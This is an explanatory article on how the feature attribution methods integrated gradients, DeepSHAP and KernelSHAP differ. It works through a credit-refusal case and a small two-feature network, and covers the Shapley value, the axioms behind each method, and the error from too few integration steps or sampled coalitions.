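# Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP: How the Three Attribution Methods Differ and How They Compare

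## What an attribution method does

A feature attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its predictions, and gives each input feature a number for its share of that prediction. A feature is any quantity that goes into the model, such as a person's debt, the brightness of a pixel or a sensor reading. The methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a model after training and leave it unchanged. Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP are three such methods, all from 2017. All three produce shares that add up, but the shares can differ between methods for the same model and input.

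### A refused applicant

Under Regulation B, a United States lender that declines a consumer's credit application must give clear reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*). With a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each item in the credit file, the reasons are the items on which the applicant lost the most points. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no such list of points, because the effect of one item depends on the others.

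Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, work through a case of this kind with simulated credit records and a model that sums many small decision trees. One refused applicant has an account more than 90 days past due and uses 53 percent of a revolving credit limit of $30,809. The model's output is the log odds of default, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Sudjianto and Burakov compare the applicant with 50 others who only just passed. The applicant's score is 1.76 higher than the average of those 50, which corresponds to odds of default nearly six times as high. They then divide the 1.76 among six groups of features:

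| Feature group | Share of the score gap |
|---|---|
| Delinquency (late payments) | +1.87 |
| Age of the credit file | +0.40 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 |
| Public record | −0.13 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 |
| Total | 1.76 |

Late payments account for more than the whole gap, and four small favourable entries offset the excess. A refusal letter would therefore list the late account first. But this result depends on the 50 applicants used for comparison. When the applicant is compared with passing applicants whose files are more similar, revolving credit becomes the largest item. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because this change is unusually large.

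### One prediction, and one model

The table concerns one person, and a ranking of features over a whole dataset can differ from it. Across the refused applicants in the same simulation, late payments were the largest item for 57 percent and revolving credit for 26 percent. A lender who gave every refused applicant the top reason from the overall ranking would give the wrong reason to about four in ten.

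Combining many single explanations into a general picture is legitimate and common. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) stacked the explanations of individual predictions from a census model that estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, which suggested to them that many people had reported a joint income. A single explanation would hardly reveal that sort of flaw in a dataset.

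An attribution explains the model, but readers can mistake it for an explanation of the world. The refused applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet the length of the credit history counts against the applicant by 0.40. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that a short credit history lowers the risk when a person uses much of the available credit, and the model learned that pattern. The +0.40 correctly describes the model, but it is not evidence that a long credit history is a bad sign in actual lending.

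They also computed how much the log odds of default rise once one learns the state of the applicant's revolving credit, given everything else in the file. The increase was 1.05, whereas the attribution had been −0.07. Both numbers are right, because the attribution describes a difference between scores and not the information that a feature carries about default, which the increase in log odds describes.

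Which of the two a person needs depends on their purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the refused applicant with a biologist looking for the genes that govern a patient's response to a cancer drug. The applicant needs to know about this bank's model, whatever its faults. The biologist wants to know about the genes and has little interest in the particular model, since many others would fit the data equally well.

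People often use these numbers to judge what would happen if the applicant paid off the card. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this causal question from attribution. An attribution answers it only under assumptions about how the data arose, and users of the methods rarely state them.

### Baselines, completeness and gradients

Every attribution method divides up the difference between a prediction and a reference output, so it needs one or more reference inputs, and the choice of these matters a good deal. A *baseline* is a single reference input, such as one passing applicant, or an all-black image for a network that recognises objects. A *background set* is a sample of reference inputs over which a method averages its attributions, such as the 50 applicants above.

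*Completeness* requires the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. With a background set, the average prediction over the set replaces the baseline prediction. Papers also call this property efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats it as a sanity check that matters most where people use the model's score as a number, such as an insurance premium. The check is easy to pass, since a method could do so by dividing the difference equally among the features or by giving all of it to one feature chosen at random.

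A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. The most common such function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The *gradient* of the output is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients, which are the same for every input. In a network, they vary from input to input, and a feature's slope is zero when every path from it to the output passes through an inactive ReLU. The gradient at the input can therefore miss a feature that made a large difference to the output between the baseline and the input. Integrated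 gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along the straight line between those two points.

### The Shapley value

If a model only adds up separate effects, each feature's share of a change in the output is the change in that feature's own term. Shares are harder to assign when features interact. Nair and colleagues show this with a model that contains the product of two features, where the product depends on both and so can't be credited to either one alone.

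In an invented example, a late payment alone raises an applicant's score by 1.0, heavy use of credit alone raises it by 0.4, and the two together raise it by 2.0. If the late payment is added first, it is credited with 1.0 and heavy use with the remaining 1.0. If heavy use is added first, it is credited with 0.4 and the late payment with the remaining 1.6. Nothing in the model favours either order, so it is natural to average the two results, which gives 1.3 to the late payment and 0.7 to heavy use.

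The Shapley value does the same for any number of features. Its language comes from game theory, where the features are players in a joint venture. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up, and ask how to pay each of them. A *coalition* S is the subset of features that keep their actual values while the others take values from the baseline or the background set, and v(S) is the model's output for that mixture. With N the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

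$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the marginal contribution of i, the change in output when i joins the coalition S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all n! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it joins second, and 1/3 when it joins last. The formula therefore gives the average marginal contribution of i over all orderings.

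Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the output with all features present minus the output with none, which is completeness under its older name.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output of any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
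- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two other games, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Arguments for SHAP rely heavily on the proof, but it applies only to the function v. It does not cover how to turn a model into v, which requires deciding what the model should do about a feature that is "absent". In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) examine several published ways of doing this and find that they lead to very different attributions, even though each is a Shapley value and the theorem applies to it.

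The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The sum runs over every coalition of features, and n features form 2^n coalitions. Sudjianto and Burakov could do the exact calculation because they had only six groups of features, which required 64 evaluations of the model for each reference applicant, or 3,200 for a comparison with 50. With 30 features, each reference applicant would require more than a billion evaluations. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP estimate the result with less computation.

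### An example with two features

One small function makes it possible to compare the methods by hand:

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

The input is (4, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is ReLU(4 − 1 − 1) = 2 at the input and ReLU(0 − 1 − 0) = 0 at the baseline, where the outer ReLU turns the −1 into zero. By completeness, every method's attributions to x1 and x2 must therefore sum to 2.

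Raising x1 can only increase the output, and raising x2 can only decrease it. But x2 has no effect unless x1 is above 1, so the contribution of x2 depends on the value of x1 when x2 changes. The late payment and the heavy use of credit depended on each other in the same way, but this example is small enough to work out by hand.

The function comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it to show that some methods give different attributions to two networks that give the same output for every input. They evaluated it at (3, 1), where integrated gradients and the Shapley value happen to agree. The two attributions differ at (4, 1).

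### Where the methods come from

Shapley introduced the Shapley value for cooperative games in 1953. In 1974 he and Robert Aumann extended it to continuous quantities, and economists later used the extension to divide a project's cost among participants who demand different amounts of it. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline backwards through a network in a single pass, appeared as a preprint in 2016. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presented it more fully and added separate treatment of positive and negative contributions. Lundberg and Lee had meanwhile pointed out that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values, and Shrikumar and colleagues went on to discuss the connection. Also in 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which applies the Aumann–Shapley method to a network,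 and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that estimate the Shapley values of a model's prediction in different ways. KernelSHAP works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs for selected inputs. It fits a weighted regression to the outputs for many coalitions of features. Other members of the family are faster because each exploits the properties of one type of model. There is a version for linear models, a later one for trees, and DeepSHAP for neural networks, which builds on DeepLIFT.

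In their survey, Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley-based explanations, which differ in how they estimate Shapley values and how they treat absent features. Saying "I ran SHAP" therefore doesn't fully specify the method used.

The access each method requires often determines the choice before quality is considered. DeepSHAP needs access to every layer of the network and to the value of each unit at both the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients needs only enough access to compute the network's gradients, which standard deep-learning software does with one command. Neither works on the credit model used to refuse the applicant above, which is a collection of decision trees. It has no layers to pass differences through, and its output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. KernelSHAP would work on it, even for an outside examiner who could only submit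 records and read the scores.

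## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients along a straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature and one ReLU to show how the gradient at the input can miss a feature's effect:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A model has one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input value of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so multiplying the feature by its gradient gives an attribution of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1.

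Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find faults in models. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein, several atoms received identical attributions although their neighbours differed. The network treated these atoms alike because its architecture did not fully combine the features of single atoms with those of atom pairs. In another network, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, they found that the name "charles" triggered the prediction of a yes-or-no question.

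### The formula and its proof

Any point on the straight line from baseline x′ to input x has the form x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of F with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets an attribution of zero.

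Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the model's output at the point α, so that g(0) is the baseline prediction and g(1) is the prediction. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

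The proof of completeness has to allow for points where a network has no slope, such as the corner of a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, objected that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase rises from 0 to 1 without a jump, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for Lipschitz continuous functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Common deep networks meet this condition.

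The gradient must also exist at almost every point of the path itself, which is not always the case. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along the path, and the function is not differentiable where they are equal, so the attributions are undefined. Software will still return an answer, because it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero. Writing the function as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives all the credit to x2, while writing it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1.

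### The two-feature example

The function is F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), and the straight line from (0, 0) to (4, 1) consists of the points (4α, α). Inside the outer ReLU, the value at such a point is 4α − 1 − α = 3α − 1. This is negative until α reaches 1/3, so on the first third of the path the output is 0 and both slopes are zero. On the last two thirds, the gradient is (1, −1). The attributions are

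- for x1: 4 × 2/3 = 8/3
- for x2: 1 × (−2/3) = −2/3

The attributions sum to 2, as completeness requires. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would have given 4 and −1, which sum to 3.

### How many steps

For most networks there is no closed formula for the integral, so the software takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

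With five steps in the two-feature example, the points are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Four of the five lie beyond 1/3, so the average slopes are 0.8 and −0.8 instead of the exact 2/3 and −2/3. The attributions are then 3.2 and −0.8, which sum to 2.4 instead of 2. With fifty steps, 34 points lie beyond 1/3, so the attributions are 2.72 and −0.68, which sum to 2.04.

The difference between this sum and the actual change in the output is the *completeness gap*. Computing the gap takes only two predictions, so a user can check it and add steps if it is too large. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the actual change. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

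A large gap proves that there are too few steps, but the gap can be small even when there are too few. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in integrating g′, which is the total over all features. Errors in separate features can cancel in that total, so Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error.

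The errors can cancel completely. For ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3), the exact attributions are 2 and −2. Five steps give 2.4 and −2.4. Each is off by a fifth, but they sum to 0, the correct total, so the gap is zero. Repeating the calculation with ten steps reveals the error, since the values change to 2.1 and −2.1. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, checks both the gap and the correlation between attributions at m and 2m steps. Correlation would miss the error here because both values shrink in proportion, so comparing the values themselves is safer.

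How fast the error falls depends on how smooth the model is. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L along a straight segment of length d, the error in the total with m steps is at most Ld²/(2m), according to *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026). Doubling the steps halves this bound. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval works better for smooth models because the error then falls with the square of the number of steps, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out. ReLU networks benefit less because their slope changes suddenly. In the two-feature example, five midpoints give a sum of 1.8, which halves the gap.

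Recent work shows how much the necessary number varies:

- For a small network and 1,012 images of a "3", *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a gap below 1 percent at eight steps. It divides the change among routes through the network, using the same kind of integral.
- In *GNN-VIEW*, 64 steps accounted for 99.99 percent of the change in the prediction.
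- On solar-wind sequences, *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) gives a mean gap below 0.01 with 128 steps.
- Among language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral models settled at about 500 steps, while a Qwen model needed more, and the experiments used 1,000 for it.
- One calculation in *XU-RS* (2026), also for a language model, used 512 points for most of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for five of them, which came to 73,216 gradient evaluations.

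Swain and Singhi measured the gap for Inception V3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs. The gap averaged 71 percent of the change in the output at 16 steps, 37 percent at 32, 17 percent at 64 and 6.6 percent at 128. A user who chose a number of steps from the lower half of the 2017 range would have got a poor approximation for this network, and would have had to check the gap to find out.

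Much of that error comes from a short stretch of the path around α = 0.1, where the network begins to recognise the image as it brightens from black and the gradients change rapidly. Swain and Singhi used 200 images to locate such stretches, then placed sample points more densely there for all other images. This cut the gap from 71 to 40 percent at 16 steps but made almost no difference at 128 steps. An exact method exists for networks made only of linear pieces, but Swain and Singhi estimate that it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models.

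### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a set of axioms that an attribution method ought to satisfy, rather than relying on experiments to make their case. They couldn't think of an empirical test that would show whether a bad result came from unnatural altered inputs, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method.

One is *sensitivity*, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different predictions, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 fails this test. Another is *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies it wherever the integral exists, because gradients depend on the function and not on how the layers are arranged. DeepLIFT and some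 other methods that pass contributions backwards do not satisfy it.

Completeness, linearity and the dummy condition carry over from the Shapley value. *Symmetry preservation* applies to two features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output. If the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

Many methods besides integrated gradients satisfy most of this list. One can move from the baseline to the input along a curve γ(α) and integrate the gradients along it:

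$$A^{\gamma}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Each curve defines a *path method*, and integrated gradients uses a straight line. All path methods satisfy completeness when the integral exists, but they divide the total differently. In the two-feature example, a path that first raises x1 from 0 to 4 and then x2 from 0 to 1 gives attributions of 3 and −1.

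In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues based their argument for the straight line on two claims, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy condition. The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that an average over several paths could also satisfy all the axioms, and that the Shapley value is such an average.

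### The counterexamples

Sundararajan and colleagues based their claim about path methods on a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't transfer to neural networks. In cost sharing, extra demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. When negative attributions are allowed, the axioms also admit paths that double back.

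For example, a model might multiply its two features, x1 and x2. Suppose the path starts at the baseline (0, 0), goes to (1, 0) and then to the input (1, 1), and makes a full lap of the square through (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) before ending at (1, 1). On the top edge, x1 falls from 1 to 0 while x2 is 1, which lowers x1's attribution by 1. On the bottom edge, x1 rises back to 1 while x2 is 0, which adds nothing. The attributions are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They have the correct sum, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x1's attribution is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output. No monotone path, meaning one on which no feature reverses direction, can give this result, and neither can an average of monotone paths.

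Lerma and Lucas disproved the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. In the two-feature example, the inputs are 4 and 1, so symmetry does not constrain the path. A method could therefore use a curve there and a straight line wherever the features match. Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line.

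### The repaired results

Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the claim about path methods by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. Under this axiom, attributions can't be negative if moving the features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, which rules out the lap round the square. The methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and the dummy condition are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof covers smooth models and extends to ReLU networks where the attributions exist.

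Lundstrom and Razaviyayn went on to show that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity |
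| All methods with a baseline, for smooth models | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under polynomial approximation |

*Affine scale invariance* means that attributions don't change with the units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature. Requiring it closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If all features differ between the baseline and the input, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. The features then equal one another at both ends of the path, so symmetry requires the path to be straight.

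*Proportionality* requires that when a model's output depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this looks more natural for investors dividing a return than for a machine-learning model. *Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if F is never steeper in one feature than G is in another, the first feature's attribution per unit of change cannot be larger than the second's.

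Integrated gradients divides the credit for a product according to how many times each feature appears as a factor. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, where x1 gets 100/101 of the credit. They find this fairer than the Shapley value's equal split, though someone who regards both features as equally indispensable to the product could reasonably disagree.

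The repaired theorems are sound, but only readers who already accept the additional axioms will find them persuasive. They also take the baseline as given, so they don't help in choosing one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### Noisy gradients and other paths

On images, integrated gradients often highlights scattered background pixels. Too few steps can cause this, which using more steps fixes. But a deep network's gradients can also fluctuate sharply over short distances, and even an exact integral would include those fluctuations. *IDGI* (2023) identifies another source: part of each step is in a direction that doesn't change the output, but it still adds positive and negative amounts to individual features' attributions. These amounts cancel only when summed across the features.

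The attributions can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks there may be no fixed limit on how much a small change in the input changes the attributions. The function max(x1, x2) is again an example. With baseline (0, 0), all the credit goes to x1 when the input is (1.001, 1) and to x2 when it is (1, 1.001).

One response is to choose a different path. A new path generally changes the exact attributions, whereas moving the sample points affects only the numerical error. Sarpong and Commey list the path among the choices that a study should report. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to avoid regions with large gradients. Swain and Singhi found that this made completeness much harder to reach in practice. The completeness gap was still 61 percent at 128 steps, against 6.6 percent for the straight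 line, possibly because the guided path shifts with the number and position of the steps.

Newer proposals replace the straight line with paths meant to avoid different problems. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a geodesic, the shortest route under a distance measure derived from the network. The cohort-path study of genotypes runs its path through observed data points, so that the model isn't evaluated on unrealistic mixtures. It explicitly does not claim that realistic points guarantee a smaller integration error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows an assumed causal structure among the features. Its attributions satisfy completeness in theory, but the software must also estimate the path's direction numerically, which adds an error that the straight line doesn't have.

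Other variants change what the attributions add up to. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces each point on the path with a probability distribution. For an image, the attributions then explain the average prediction over noisy copies. In the comparison, this method used 50 steps with ten random samples each, while ordinary integrated gradients used 50 steps in all. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses a version that gives some parts of the path more weight than others, and shows that completeness then generally fails. In the two-feature example, a weight of 2α, which favours points near the input, changes the sum from 2 to 2.67.

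None of these paths is both as simple as the straight line and as well supported by axioms. They are worth using only if they explain actual models better, and whether they do depends on how one measures faithfulness.

### What the model must provide

Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes continuously with its inputs. On a collection of decision trees, such as the credit model, it would give every feature an attribution of zero, no matter how much the prediction differed from the baseline prediction.

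Categorical features, such as a word or a type of loan, raise a related difficulty because there are no intermediate values between categories. Neural networks usually convert each category into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned during training. The method can integrate along a line between two embeddings and add up the attributions of each word's numbers, but the points between the two embeddings don't correspond to any word. Even the all-zeros embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend as a baseline for text isn't a valid input.

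The user must also decide which output to explain. A classifier usually ends by converting an unbounded score, the *logit*, into a probability between 0 and 1. When a prediction is confident, the probability barely changes as the logit changes. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) applies the method to the logit for this reason, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* also applies it to the logit. The attributions then sum to a change in the logit, so a user can't read them as percentage points of probability.

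## KernelSHAP: estimating Shapley values by regression

KernelSHAP requires only a model's outputs, so it can explain the tree-based credit model as well as a neural network.

Lundberg and Lee also made a theoretical case for the Shapley value. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties. *Local accuracy* is their name for completeness. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution is at least as large too.

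Like Shapley's theorem, this one applies only once v, the output for each coalition, is fixed. KernelSHAP normally defines v by interventional replacement, which ignores any dependence between the absent features and the ones that keep their values. With v fixed, each feature has exactly one Shapley value, so a difference between two runs of KernelSHAP is a numerical error that more computation can reduce.

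### The algorithm

KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME, a 2016 method that makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. LIME gives some copies more weight than others, using a rule its designers chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee kept the regression and worked out which weights make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values. While writing the paper, they learned that econometricians already had an equivalent result from 1988.

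To explain one prediction, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Draw a number of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, make one copy of the input per row of the background set. The copy keeps the actual values of the features in the coalition and takes the others from that row.
3. Run the model on these copies and average the outputs, which gives v(S).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) from the list of features in S. Its coefficients are the attributions.

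With M features, and s for the number of features in S, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{S} \pi(s)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

Here φ₀ is a constant and the binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of size s. (Some faithfulness scores have a similar form, which gives KernelSHAP an advantage on them.)

For four features, the weight is 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 for a single feature, 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 for a pair and 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25 for three features. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they come closest to isolating one feature. The model's output with only one feature present shows what that feature does alone, and the output with only that feature missing shows what removing it changes, while a medium-sized coalition mixes many effects.

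The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. Any error there would make the sum infinite, so the linear model has to match both outputs exactly. This means that φ₀ equals v(∅) and the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), as completeness requires. The software imposes both constraints in advance, which leaves an ordinary regression with M − 1 free coefficients.

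### Why these weights work

Take two features i and j, and let T stand for any coalition that contains neither. At the best fit, moving a little credit from j to i cannot reduce the error. Setting the derivative in that direction to zero gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{\sum_T \pi(t+1)\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T \pi(t+1)}$$

where t is the size of T. The difference between the two coefficients is thus a weighted average of how much more i adds to a coalition than j does. With KernelSHAP's weights, each T has a share of t!(M − t − 2)!/(M − 1)! in that average. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same average with the same shares. All the differences between features therefore agree, and so do the totals, which means that the coefficients are the Shapley values.

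Other weights also give attributions with the correct sum, but these generally aren't Shapley values. For instance, weighting every coalition equally gives the least-squares prenucleolus, a different solution from game theory that Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) use for comparison in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### The two-feature example

For F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (4, 1) with baseline (0, 0), there are four coalitions. The output is 0 with no features present and 2 with both. With x1 alone it is F(4, 0) = 3, and with x2 alone it is F(0, 1) = 0. Both single-feature coalitions have weight 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 1/2, so the fit minimises

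$$\tfrac12(3 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12(0 - \phi_2)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$$

Substituting φ₂ = 2 − φ₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives φ₁ = 2.5 and φ₂ = −0.5. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orderings gives the same values. If x1 comes first, it adds 3 and x2 then adds −1. If x2 comes first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 2. Integrated gradients gave different values, 8/3 and −2/3.

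For the single-feature outputs, the linear model predicts 2.5 where F returns 3, and −0.5 where F returns 0. No coefficients could match both outputs and also sum to 2, because the two features interact.

With a background set, each v(S) becomes an average of the model's outputs over that set. Suppose the set contains (0, 0) and (2, 0). The output with no features present is then the average of F(0, 0) = 0 and F(2, 0) = 1, which is 0.5. The other three outputs happen to stay the same. The attributions are now 2.25 and −0.75, which add up to the required total of 1.5.

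### Sampling error

Evaluating every coalition is practical only when there are few features. The R package kernelshap evaluates them all by default for up to 8 features, and its documentation advises against doing so for more than 10. With 10 features and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 1,022 × 100 = 102,200 model runs, far more than integrated gradients needs.

With more features, the software evaluates a sample of coalitions. In the simplest version, it draws each coalition with a probability proportional to π(s) and then fits an unweighted regression. The resulting estimates of the Shapley values change from one random sample to the next.

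An estimate can be very wrong. Suppose a model has three features and returns 6 if the first two are both present, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the third feature, so the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 0. If the sample consists of feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone, both outputs are 0, so the regression sets the first two coefficients to 0. The constraint then forces the third coefficient to be 6, although the third feature's Shapley value is 0.

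These attributions sum to exactly the right total because the regression imposes that total for any sample. The sum therefore can't be used to detect too small a sample, whereas a completeness gap in integrated gradients can show that the user took too few steps.

The error falls predictably as the sample grows. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that for large samples the estimates are normally distributed around the true values, with a spread proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Halving the error takes four times as many sampled coalitions. In a four-feature test with 1,000 repetitions, their formula for the spread was accurate at 256 draws. The test only checks the formula, because with four features a user could evaluate all 14 coalitions and get the exact answer.

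In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) used the same rate of decline, which they had only observed at the time, to decide when to stop sampling. They estimate the standard deviation of each attribution from several smaller runs, and stop when the largest falls below, say, 1 percent of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If that ratio is 4 percent after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1 percent takes about 16,000. Over 250 runs, their forecasts of the number required were somewhat too high, though less so as the sample grew.

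### The software's defaults

The SHAP library, the usual implementation, has no such stopping rule for its default sample. According to the library's current documentation, KernelSHAP evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions per prediction for M features, unless the user sets another number. That is enough to cover every coalition when there are at most 11 features. With 12 features, the default is 2,072 evaluations for 4,094 coalitions, and with 30 it is 2,108 for more than a billion. The number of evaluations per feature falls from 188 with 11 features to 70 with 30 and about 4 with 1,000.

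The other default, which affects the attributions more directly, is to keep only the ten features that look most important. The software selects them with a lasso, a regression that penalises coefficients so that some become zero, and gives all other features an attribution of zero.

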